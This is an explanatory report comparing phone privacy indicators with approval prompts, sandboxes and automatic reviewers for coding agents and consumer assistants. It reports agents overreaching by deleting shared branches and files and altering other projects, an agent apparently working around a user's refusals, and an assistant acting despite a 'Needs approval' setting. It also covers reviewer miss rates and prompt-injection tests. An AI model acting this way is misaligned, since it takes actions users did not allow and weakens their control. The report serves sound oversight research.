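Phone makers have added ways for users to see what apps do with the permissions they are granted. Since 2020, iPhones have shown a colored dot when an app uses the camera or microphone and a notice when an app reads the clipboard. Android added both in 2021. Both systems also keep a history of recent access. These features don't block access, so they help only if users act on what they see or developers change their apps in case someone does.

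### What each display records

On iPhones, a green dot means the camera is on and an orange dot means the microphone is on, according to Le Alternative's *Privacy Indicators* (2023). Android shows an icon that turns into a dot. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, the icon stays for at least five seconds even if the app used the camera for less time, and the user can tap it to see which app triggered it.

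Android 17 adds an indicator for location access, but it appears only while the app is running in the foreground. Wijesekera and colleagues found that people objected more often to access by apps they couldn't see, and the indicator leaves out much of that access.

| Display | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone dots | An app is using one of them now | What the app records and where it sends it |
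| Clipboard notice | Which app has just read the clipboard | Whether the app kept or sent the text |
| Android's privacy dashboard | When apps used the camera, microphone and location | How much data each app took, and why |
| Apple's App Privacy Report | When and how often apps used data and sensors, and which internet domains they contacted | What the apps sent to those domains |

The dashboard's history covered 24 hours in Android 12, according to Google's *Manage permissions from the privacy dashboard*, and later versions extend it to seven days. The dashboard has no timeline for contacts, calendars and some other permissions. It only labels the apps that have used them recently, as BGR's *These Built-In Android Features Show Every Privacy Permission You've Ever Granted* points out.

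Apple's report covers seven days, but it starts collecting information only after the user turns it on. Someone who turns it on because they suspect an app can't see what the app did before then.

The report's list of domains comes closest to showing what happens to data after an app reads it. Suppose a recipe app reads the contact list and connects to its developer's server a moment later. The report would look the same whether the app was helping the user send a recipe to a friend or uploading every contact. For an explanation, Apple's *About App Privacy Report* refers users to the app's privacy policy, its App Store privacy label, or the developer, all of which depend on the developer's own account.

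### The clipboard in 2020

The clipboard holds whatever a person last copied, which might be a password or a credit card number. In early 2020, iPhone apps could read it without the user noticing. Two developers, Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk, raised the problem in February. They identified TikTok and 53 other apps as reading the clipboard, according to MobileSyrup, and TikTok promised to stop.

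In June, Apple released a test version of iOS 14 that displayed a banner whenever an app read the clipboard. Digital Trends' *iOS 14 reveals TikTok still accessing copied text on iPhone's clipboard* reported that the banners showed TikTok was still reading it, as were AccuWeather, AliExpress, Call of Duty Mobile and Google News. LinkedIn and Reddit also triggered the banner, in some cases after every keystroke. *iPhone Apps Stealing Clipboard Data* (Schneier, 2020) mentions a video of the banners that had more than 87,000 views within a week.

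The companies responded quickly. According to Sophos' *iOS 14 flags TikTok, 53 other apps spying on iPhone clipboards*, TikTok said it had been checking for spam and submitted an update without the feature. A LinkedIn executive said its app had only compared the clipboard with what the user was typing, not stored or sent the contents. Neowin's *LinkedIn fixes iOS app to stop clipboard snooping* reported that LinkedIn removed the code, and Reddit promised a fix later that month.

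Researchers had made much the same accusation in the spring, with little effect on TikTok. The banner let anyone with the test version see when an app did this and film it. Those people were a small share of iPhone owners, but the updates protected everyone who installed them. Felt and colleagues had hoped that a few careful Android users might protect the rest in this way, but those users couldn't see what an app did with its access.

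This was an easy case, though, because the apps were famous enough to attract reporters and could stop reading the clipboard without losing anything their users wanted. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the other apps stopped. The banner also provided no way to check LinkedIn's claim that it hadn't stored or sent anything.

Google added a similar notice in Android 12. It doesn't appear when an app reads text copied from the same app. The Android Developers Blog (2021) advised developers to check a description of the clipboard's contents before reading them, to avoid unnecessary reads. A visible notice therefore gives even well-intentioned developers a reason to read the clipboard less.

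A notice can also alarm people about something harmless. In Tor Project's *Tor Browser (Fenix) has pasted data from clipboard" at every start*, a user of Tor Browser, which is designed for privacy, complained that Android reported a paste each time he opened the keyboard, although he hadn't pasted anything. The software may have read the clipboard for a harmless reason, but he couldn't tell from the notice. Before Android 12 came out, iMore's *Google copies, pastes iOS 14's clipboard access notifications for Android* reported that users would be able to turn the notice off, which Apple did not allow.

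### Who notices the dots

The dots matter most when an app is spying, because the user has no other sign that the camera is on. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Android users would notice them. The researchers built imitations of four popular apps, which ran in the browser on participants' own phones, and explained the dots and other new Android features beforehand. In two of the four tasks, the camera or microphone had an obvious purpose, such as taking a picture. In the other two, the app appeared to turn on the camera while the participant wrote a tweet, or the microphone while they looked for a song.

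The dot appeared during one of the hidden uses for each of the 120 people whose results counted, but only six noticed that use. The researchers then showed the others screenshots, including one with the dot, and ten more picked it out. When the use was obvious, 83% of participants recognized it with the dot and 78% recognized it without the dot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

After every task, the researchers asked participants whether the app had used the camera or microphone, which hinted at what to look for. By the fourth task, participants had answered this question three times, yet only two of the 57 who were shown the dot for the hidden microphone use noticed it. Familiarity with Android 12 or later didn't help much either, since 29 of the 33 regular users missed the hidden use.

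Nobody was really recording these people, and about two-thirds of them were between 18 and 24, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere. *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, by Guerra, Milanese and colleagues, reports a similar result from an eye-tracking experiment with 29 students. The students looked toward Android's icon for about one second on average during a quiz, and not at all during a game. The researchers tracked the students' eyes with the phone's camera and counted any look within 250 pixels of the icon, so the quiz figure may be too high.

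A bigger warning works better, at least at first. In a 38-person follow-up to the 2023 experiment, the researchers compared the dot with a pop-up that named the app and had red bands moving at the edges of the screen. With the pop-up, 27 people noticed a hidden use, compared with four with the dot. But each person saw the pop-up only a couple of times. On a real phone it would appear for every voice message and video call, and people would probably get used to it, as they did to Android's installation warnings.

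### Who opens the dashboards

There is less evidence about dashboards. In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) followed 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks in the spring of 2022. Only 20 had Android 12 and therefore the privacy dashboard. Seven of the 20 had used it, five of them less than once a month, and 11 didn't know it existed. The researchers caution that low use is expected, because people need a dashboard only when they want to check something. The feature was also less than a year old.

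These participants did have something to learn from it. When the researchers asked about permissions their apps currently held, participants knew the app had access in 49% of cases, thought it did not in 21%, and weren't sure in the rest.

People who don't use the dashboard may still manage their permissions elsewhere. Of the 132 participants, 108 had used Android's older permission manager, which lists what each app may access but not when it does so. The study app recorded 1,802 removals of permissions in the two weeks, or about 14 per person. Cao and colleagues had seen less than one per person in a month. The difference may partly arise because Prange and colleagues' count includes some permissions that Android removed automatically, and because their daily questions kept permissions on people's minds. When participants explained a removal, they most often said they didn't need the feature.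 They mentioned privacy in about three cases out of ten.

### Telling people the number

If people seldom open a dashboard, the phone can notify them instead. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2014 test of this idea, in which 23 people used their own Android phones for 22 days. In the first week, the researchers only recorded what apps accessed. In the second, participants could block individual permissions with a permission manager that Google had hidden in Android 4.3. In the last eight days, they also received one full-screen notice a day about their location, contacts, calendar or call log. The notice showed how many apps had used that data and how many times, named three of the apps, and included a button that opened the permission manager.

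| | Manager only (7 days) | Manager and daily notices (8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the manager | 22 | 22 |
| People who blocked something | 15 | 16 |
| Permissions they blocked | 272 | 122 |
| Permissions they restored | 1 | 6 |

The permission manager alone led to more blocking than the notices did later, partly because people dealt with the obvious cases first. But interest in the manager fell quickly, with 39% of participants opening it on the third day and fewer than 10% a few days later. The notices revived that interest. Of the last 122 permissions participants blocked, they blocked 95 within ten minutes of responding to a notice, and five people who had blocked nothing in the second week now blocked some.

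All eight people the researchers interviewed said the numbers had caught their attention, and participants were more likely to open the manager when the number was high. One participant, whose phone reported 4,182 uses, said, "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone." He blocked a weather app's access to his location and then deleted the app.

However, the study had no group that received a daily reminder without numbers, so some of the effect may have come from the reminder itself. The notices also described each use as "sharing", although the phone recorded only that an app had accessed the data. A weather app that checks the user's location to show the local forecast adds as much to the total as one that sells the location. People may have blocked some harmless access because the wording made it sound worse than it was.

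People responded less often to repeated notices. They opened the manager after 23 of 41 first notices about a type of data, but after only 11 of 41 when the same kind of notice came back four days later. Overall, they ignored a third of the notices. One participant dismissed a notice without reading it because it covered his running app during a run. The researchers left open whether such notices would still work after months of use.

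Blocking permissions seems to have disrupted the apps little. Participants restored only seven of the 394 permissions they had blocked. One person found that he could no longer copy and paste in Facebook. Some faults may have appeared only after the study ended, but the low number suggests that much of the access was unnecessary for what these people did with their apps. Displaying an app's access does not change how the app works unless the user then blocks something.

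### When seeing it is too late

Because the displays are so cheap, it is tempting to let apps have access freely and rely on people to object afterward. Whether that would be safe depends on how much harm an app can do before anyone responds. The apps in this table are invented:

| What the app does | What the phone shows | What the user can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A weather app checks the location every ten minutes | About 1,000 uses in a week | All later tracking |
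| A game turns on the microphone during a conversation | A dot, then an entry in the history | The rest of the recording, if the user sees the dot in time |
| A shopping app reads a password from the clipboard | A brief notice | Misuse of the password, if the user changes it quickly |
| A photo editor uploads the contact list | One recent use of contacts | Nothing |

Visibility works best for the weather app because the harm builds up gradually. A user who checks the dashboard after a week can avoid most of a year's tracking, but the company may keep that week of locations, which is enough to reveal where someone lives and works.

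The photo editor can do permanent damage by copying the contact list once. Its entry in the history is accurate but easy to overlook, especially for someone who judges apps by how often they use data. A user who finds the entry later can only stop the app from copying new contacts, whereas refusing the contacts prompt would have kept the list on the phone. Similarly, a user who reads a coding agent's log after the agent has deleted the wrong folder is too late to prevent the deletion.

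A display can therefore replace a prompt when the user is likely to notice the access and can still undo its effects. Felt and colleagues used a similar test for automatic grants. People in the experiments rarely noticed the indicator dots, so few uses of the camera, microphone or contacts would pass this test.

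## Coding agents and the approval prompt

A coding agent writes and tests software on a developer's computer. It can read and edit files and run commands. Unless something confines it, it has all the privileges of the person who started it, as traditional desktop programs do. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples.

Phones divide access by resource. This works less well for coding agents because they do much of their work in the shell, where people type commands to the operating system, and one short command can delete nearly all of the user's files. Claude Code therefore began with approval prompts for individual actions.

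### Five ways to supervise an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the dates on an invoice. The agent edits two files, runs the tests, downloads a missing package and runs the tests again. The number of prompts the developer has to answer depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each edit and command | 5 | The developer may stop reading |
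| Add a standing rule that allows the test command | 3 | A rule may allow more than the developer intended |
| Confine the agent to a sandbox and ask when it needs to go outside | 1 | The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox |
| Switch prompts off | 0 | Almost nothing stops a mistake |
| Use an automatic reviewer | 0 | The reviewer may miss a dangerous action |

Claude Code offers all five. Anthropic's March 2026 post *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the tool used to ask users to approve every edit and command by default. The post introduced an automatic reviewer, a separate model that decides for the user whether an action may run. In August, Anthropic made the reviewer the default on its individual and team plans. By late November, it was the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Users can switch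 back to prompts, and employers can turn the reviewer off.

Codex relies first on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, says that by default the operating system keeps Codex off the network and stops it from changing files outside the project. Codex can edit files and run commands within those limits without asking. When it needs to go further, it asks the user, who can have an automatic reviewer answer instead. Users can also remove both the sandbox and the prompts, but OpenAI advises against this.

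Claude Code's sandbox is optional. Anthropic describes it as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because users have to configure each new thing the agent needs.

### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, the company reported 93%. It suspects approval fatigue, the same habituation researchers found with phone permissions.

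The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reviews every command perfectly will approve 99% of them. A better indication is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of this gap is unrelated to safety, because users also reject plans to ask for changes, but they are evidently reading the plans.

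Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only a raw command on a single line. A developer may recognize the command without knowing what it will do, especially if it runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command beginning with the name of an interpreter, such as Python, which permits almost anything because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with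 rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of users had a rule this broad.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of them allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had a rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with all the checks turned off.

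These users probably wanted to stop the prompts, not to give an agent unlimited access. For someone who has approved the same Python script 20 times, a broad rule is the quickest way to do that. Android developers requested unnecessary permissions for a similar reason, to avoid interruptions later.

### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle requests:

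| Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The researchers recruited people through professional contacts and social media and did not observe them at work. They think the last figure is probably too low, since people may not notice or admit that they have become careless. Still, about three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

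Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. That makes sense for source code, which reading can't damage. Read-only access to a file of passwords is riskier, because the agent can leak them. Most respondents (61.7%) said they would never allow access to sensitive data. A prompt that shows only a command may not reveal which files the command will read.

Interviewees also said that prompts make an agent less useful. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests.

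### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

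| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer blocked 89%. Using both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands it missed. They caught 15% of those it blocked, so they did little to make up for its mistakes by noticing different things.

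The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose how many prompts each tester saw before a dangerous command. If it didn't, part of the drop could be because people who click quickly reached 50 prompts more often.

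Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if customers are comfortable letting its agent run for longer. The testers had no real project to lose. Developers with unsaved work at risk might read more carefully, although those on a deadline might not. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which may have been easier for the reviewer to catch than actions that are dangerous only in a particular company's systems. Even so, the gap is so large that these problems would have to be severe to reverse the result.

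The experiment also compared the reviewer with these testers' actual behavior rather than with careful reading. In March, Anthropic had acknowledged that the reviewer was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewer. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often such actions happened overall.

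### How the reviewer decides

Claude Code doesn't send every action to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the later documentation describe roughly this order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, but sets aside the very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without review.
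3. It sends most other actions to the reviewer. A fast first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer bases its decisions on the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence whether it approves an action.

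The reviewer checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. The second check matters because many of the problems at Anthropic involved an agent going beyond the task it was given. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), and it tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the reviewer blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full control of the account.

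The reviewer tries to apply least privilege to each action, using what the user has said about the task, a check that phone permissions lack. This check is much finer-grained than any rule a user could write in advance, but it depends on a model interpreting the request correctly.

### Wrong blocks and missed dangers

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

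| Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Cases of overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes the reviewer much less annoying but also less safe. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 actions will be wrongly blocked about twice. Usually the agent finds another way and the user never has to step in. At 8.5%, it would be wrongly blocked more than 40 times, enough to make it much less useful.

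The 17% miss rate is the most worrying figure, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for tidier proposed code changes, but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, so these rates may not describe the current version.

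OpenAI's results are similar. Its reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. The first figure is hard to interpret because users may have approved some requests out of habit, and the reviewer may have been right to refuse those.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on users with 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The sandbox therefore prevented most of the interruptions, and the reviewer prevented nearly all the rest.

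Anthropic also had outside companies test its reviewer. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, helped find weaknesses, and after Anthropic made changes, the miss rate on Apollo's deliberately difficult tests fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic paid for an evaluation, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models with the reviewer on, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the newest Claude models without the reviewer, so it had almost no successful attacks to stop in this test. Both companies worked with or for Anthropic, which published the results.

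### After a refusal

An agent that can't run one command may look for another that does the same thing, unlike a phone app that has been refused a permission. This is often helpful, for example when the agent finds a way to finish the task without a password it was refused.

A refusal can also fail to stop what the user wanted to prevent. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he thought it had found a way around his refusals. The researchers recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, such as between "don't open this password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password".

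Claude Code partly supports this. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't send changes to the shared project, the reviewer blocks any attempt to do so until the user lifts the ban. But the ban exists only in the conversation, so it may disappear when a long conversation is shortened to fit what the model can process. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule forbidding the action.

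Rules that match commands can miss other ways of doing the same thing. For example, a rule against the usual command for deleting files doesn't stop an agent from deleting them with a line of Python. Standing rules also did worse than approving each action in an experiment by Yan, which the next section describes.

Some overreach never triggers a refusal because the agent stays within its permissions. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a folder containing several projects and asked it to change one, but it changed others as well.

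### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a common nickname for running an agent with approval prompts turned off. Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated how an attack could work, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm.

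Automatic approval of all actions contributed to 80 reports, and prompts that didn't explain an action's effects contributed to 31. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its work.

The 80 reports of damage with prompts off are 28% of the total, but that share alone doesn't show that automatic approval raises the risk. It has to be compared with the share of all agent use that had prompts off. In Claude Code that was a quarter of interactive sessions, so 28% is not obviously out of proportion. Public reports also overrepresent dramatic accidents and leave out those that nobody noticed or bothered to describe.

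The reports are better evidence of what can go wrong. Some agents misunderstood the task, such as one that deleted files the user had asked it to archive. Others made small technical errors with large effects. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", using a command that a tired user could easily have approved. The shell treats "~" as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

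In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. In 40% of the reports with a clear outcome, the user could not fully recover from the losses, while in 31% the damage was easy to fix.

Sandboxes have helped only partly. They can stop an agent from reaching beyond the project to the rest of the computer, but they leave the project exposed. They also block legitimate work, such as running tests that need files elsewhere. The agent then asks to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these requests some users turn the sandbox off.

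### Fewer prompts, and undoing mistakes

Anthropic says that people at its business customers who use the automatic reviewer complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). These people chose to use the reviewer, and may already have been more productive or had more work suited to agents. The figure also doesn't measure whether the extra code was good. Fewer interruptions plausibly help, since an agent can keep working overnight, but a fair estimate would require assigning the reviewer to some developers at random.

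Developers who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupt the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. This supervision works only if developers step in before the agent does something they can't undo.

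Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes more of an agent's mistakes reversible. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo those changes, and the user reviews the remaining ones together at the end. Reading a private file can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user first.

In the researchers' own tests of YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't take back an email or restore a database on someone else's server.

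## Consumer assistants: connectors, standing rules and predicted consent

Coding agents mostly work for people who can read a command, but assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now take similar actions for people who can't. They act in accounts that may hold years of private email. Someone who wants help planning a trip may have to decide whether the assistant can read their messages, spend their money and change their calendar.

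### What assistants ask

When a user connects an assistant to Gmail, Google first asks whether the assistant's maker may access the account. The assistant's own settings then determine what the model may do with that access and when it has to check with the user.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined these settings in five products in late May and early June 2026. They used new accounts, a Gmail address set up for the test and an ordinary folder on a computer. They asked each assistant to do simple tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under every available setting. Then they withdrew the access to check whether it had ended.

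| Product | What it could reach in the test | What the user could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | Gmail, through a connector | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each kind of action |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Gmail, through a connector | Yes or no to each action, with no way to approve in advance |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | A folder on the computer | Whether to grant access to the folder, and whether to allow deletion |
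| Codex | A folder on the computer | Prompts, or an automatic reviewer for every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Websites, through a remote browser | Nothing |

Of the last two ChatGPT products in the table, chat needed approval to use Gmail, while agent mode opened the same mailbox through the browser without asking. Careful connector settings do little good if the assistant can reach the same account through a web page, as a browser extension with access to every website can.

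Some browser agents ask for permission. Since November 2025, users of Claude's Chrome extension have been able to approve a plan and let Claude carry it out without further prompts, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, so it may be better to ask for approval of a plan than of each action.

### Settings that misled users

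Michael and Roesner set Claude to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, then asked for a draft, which Claude created without seeking approval. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. When they asked Claude why, it responded that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the log supports the conclusion that something other than the user approved the action. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

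The user had chosen the only setting that was supposed to make the assistant ask first. The alternatives were to always allow the action or to block it completely, so a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to ensure that. Asking may matter less for drafts, since an unwanted one is easy to delete and someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one.

Once a user had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw that access in the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when reopened, despite an on-screen warning that suggested otherwise. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent ways to revoke access were to use the operating system's controls, where it had any, or to uninstall the app. Android, by comparison, revokes permissions from apps unused for about three months.

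Other assistants have similar faults. Michael and Roesner summarize a survey of 18 web agents that Zhang and Wang presented at the CHI 2026 conference. The survey found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for revoking them. It also found that the permission that took effect could be broader than the one the user had selected on screen.

### Changes since June

These products change quickly, so an observation from June may not hold in November. On October 22, Anthropic announced that its automatic reviewer would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, starting the following week. This made automatic approval, which Michael and Roesner had found operating without notice, an announced default. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement what "Needs approval" now does.

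Users can still opt out in at least some apps. In Claude Science, the reviewer lets the app use connectors without asking about every step, but users can turn the reviewer off in the settings, according to Anthropic (2026).

The test results that Anthropic published with the change cover only Claude Code and may not carry over to email and calendars. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous for almost anyone, but an email to a former employer may be routine for one user and disastrous for another. A reviewer given only the request and the proposed action could easily miss the difference.

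Meanwhile, Claude can now access and do more. In July, Anthropic let its Microsoft 365 connector send email, manage calendars and edit files as well as search, if an organization's administrators turn this on. In September, it began making Cowork's abilities available in every conversation, so users no longer have to choose a separate mode before giving Claude a larger task. This is convenient, but it removes a step at which users might have noticed that they were asking Claude to do more than answer a question. In November, Anthropic began letting customers in the United States link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts. Its release notes up to November 12 list no new way to withdraw Cowork's access to a folder.

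### An experiment with standing rules

Standing rules, such as "never delete anything", could spare users from constant prompts and from relying on an opaque reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions as it sorted an inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. The simulation used no real money or accounts.

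The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that they were traveling. Each participant used one of three designs:

- With prompts, the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With the automatic reviewer, a model had decided beforehand that eight actions could run, and the participant decided the other ten.
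- With standing rules, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began. The categories were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Prompt for every action | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
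| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach: after statistical adjustment, 20 percentage points less than prompts and 14.5 points less than the reviewer. People with rules each let through about one more unrequested action than people in the other groups. Nearly all the required work went through in every group, so rules had no advantage there. People with rules saw far fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but they spent much of the time they saved writing the rules. The saving would probably grow in a longer trial, because people write the rules only once.

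Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a company that judged these designs by asking users how in control they felt would have missed the difference.

### Why the rules did so little

Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask", and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Rules are supposed to spare users from deciding at the moment of action, but an "ask" rule still requires them to.

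| Rule | Times chosen | Overreach actions it covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

When the assistant then asked to take an overreach action, participants approved 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group prompted for every action and 46% in the reviewer group. The rate was higher for each of the seven actions. For example, 17 of the 23 people whose rule was "ask" let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the group prompted for every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 by hand.

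Selection may explain part of this. The people most worried about private messages could choose "never", which left more relaxed people to answer the prompts. But that can't explain the whole difference, because the 40% blocking rate includes everything the "never" rules stopped. People may also have read the prompts less carefully because they felt that writing a rule had dealt with the risk, though Yan's data can't confirm this.

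Some participants also changed their minds. Before the day began, everyone answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a person in the rules group said the assistant should never do something but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

"Ask" is a reasonable answer when the category is too broad. Someone who chooses "never" for spending can't get a ride to the airport, but choosing "allow" may lead to an unwanted lounge pass. No task that day required private information, so "never" would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking any task. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for it. They didn't know what the tasks would be, and on a real day they might have needed the assistant to find something in their messages.

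The reviewer group had a similar problem. The reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, but people then approved nearly half of them. If the reviewer had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport. Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions by itself, so Yan's result for this group isn't a test of that design.

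### How far to trust the result

Yan planned to assign everyone at random, but the rules group ended up small, and later recruits went straight into it. They might have differed from the people who joined earlier. However, the later recruits did not create the result, because the gaps were larger among the 94 people from the first round than in the full sample, at 25 points between rules and prompts and 19 points between rules and the reviewer. Only 16 of those 94 had used rules, which is surprisingly few if everyone had the same chance of each design. More people may have given up on the rules version before finishing, in which case even the first groups were not fully comparable.

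The difference from the reviewer also became statistically uncertain once Yan corrected for making several comparisons. The difference from prompts remained.

One of the seven actions counted as unwanted may not have been. It was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which between 84% and 100% of people approved when asked. Leaving it out raises the blocking rates to about 68%, 60% and 45% but doesn't change their order.

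The simulation was short, and people may guard their own bank account more carefully than a fictional one. The experiment's four rules were also crude and broad. They did not protect people who mostly chose "ask", but narrower rules might do better.

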